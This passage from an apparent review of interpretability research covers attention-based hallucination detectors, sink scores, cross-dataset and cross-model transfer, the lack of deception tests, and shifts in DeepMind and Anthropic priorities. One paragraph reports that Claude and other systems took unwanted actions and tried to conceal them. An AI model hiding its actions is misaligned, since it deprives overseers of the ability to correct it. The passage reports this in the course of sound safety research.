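|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Token 2 receives an average attention of (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25, and its attention to itself is 0.4, so its eigenvalue is 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. The calculation needs only the attention that a token receives and its attention to itself.

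Two members of the same team and a new co-author pointed out in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) that the first quantity was already known as a sink score. Attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention despite having little meaning, such as the marker at the start of a text. The graph spectrum had worked mostly because it contained this simpler measurement. In tests covering seven datasets and four models, a detector trained on sink scores alone outperformed the eigenvalues and other attention-based methods in the vast majority of cases.

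*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) objects to such detectors on other grounds. It proves that features computed from a symmetrized attention matrix, which treats a connection from one token to another like its reverse, can't capture the direction of information flow. It applies this result to the graph eigenvalues, but the original Laplacian is not symmetrized, and its eigenvalues do depend on direction. The objection fits *CHORD* (2026) better, which symmetrized the attention matrices when adapting the method to work across models.

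#### Transfer to new data and to lies

A detector has little practical use if it works only on the kind of question it was trained on. Li and colleagues report no tests of their detector on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Binkowski and Janiak's team ran such tests, and their eigenvalue-based detector lost about as much accuracy as the other attention-based methods, and in several cases less. All the methods transferred poorly to TruthfulQA, perhaps because it has only 817 questions and an uneven mix of true and false answers.

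Transferring a detector between models is also difficult because models differ in their numbers of layers and heads. *CHORD* had to replace the separate values for each head with the mean and standard deviation within a layer before applying a detector from one model to another. A more elaborate spectrum does not reliably help either. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) replaces the Laplacian with another matrix built from attention and finds that the new matrix's 16 leading eigenvalues are competitive, but not uniformly better.

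None of these studies tests deception. Their labels record only whether an answer was wrong, so they don't distinguish a model that repeats a common misconception from one that knowingly misleads its user. To test a lie detector, researchers would need cases where they know that the model represents the truth but states something else. There is little reliable frequency-based work on this problem, and good scores on trivia questions are weak evidence that these methods would detect deception.

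### Full reverse engineering in large models

The teams with the most experience of reverse engineering have been moving away from it as a primary goal. Nanda, Chughtai and Engels led three of the studies described above. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they and five colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI, and to measuring progress by results.

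Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools for doing this already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

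A change of priorities is only indirect evidence that full reverse engineering can't be done at scale, because a team could set aside a feasible long-term project for more urgent work. Lindsey also cites urgency as a reason for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less than it used to. Claude and other systems have also taken unwanted actions, including attempts to conceal what they had done, and investigators need to know what led to them. Still, this team had the weights, the computing power and years of practice, and it did not get a complete account of a large model.

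Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He finds that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in image models with better architectures, compared with almost none in an older model. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters.

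If he is right, analysts could study many neurons without first decomposing the network into other features. They might still have to find the right way to arrange the inputs, as Nguyen did for multiplication.
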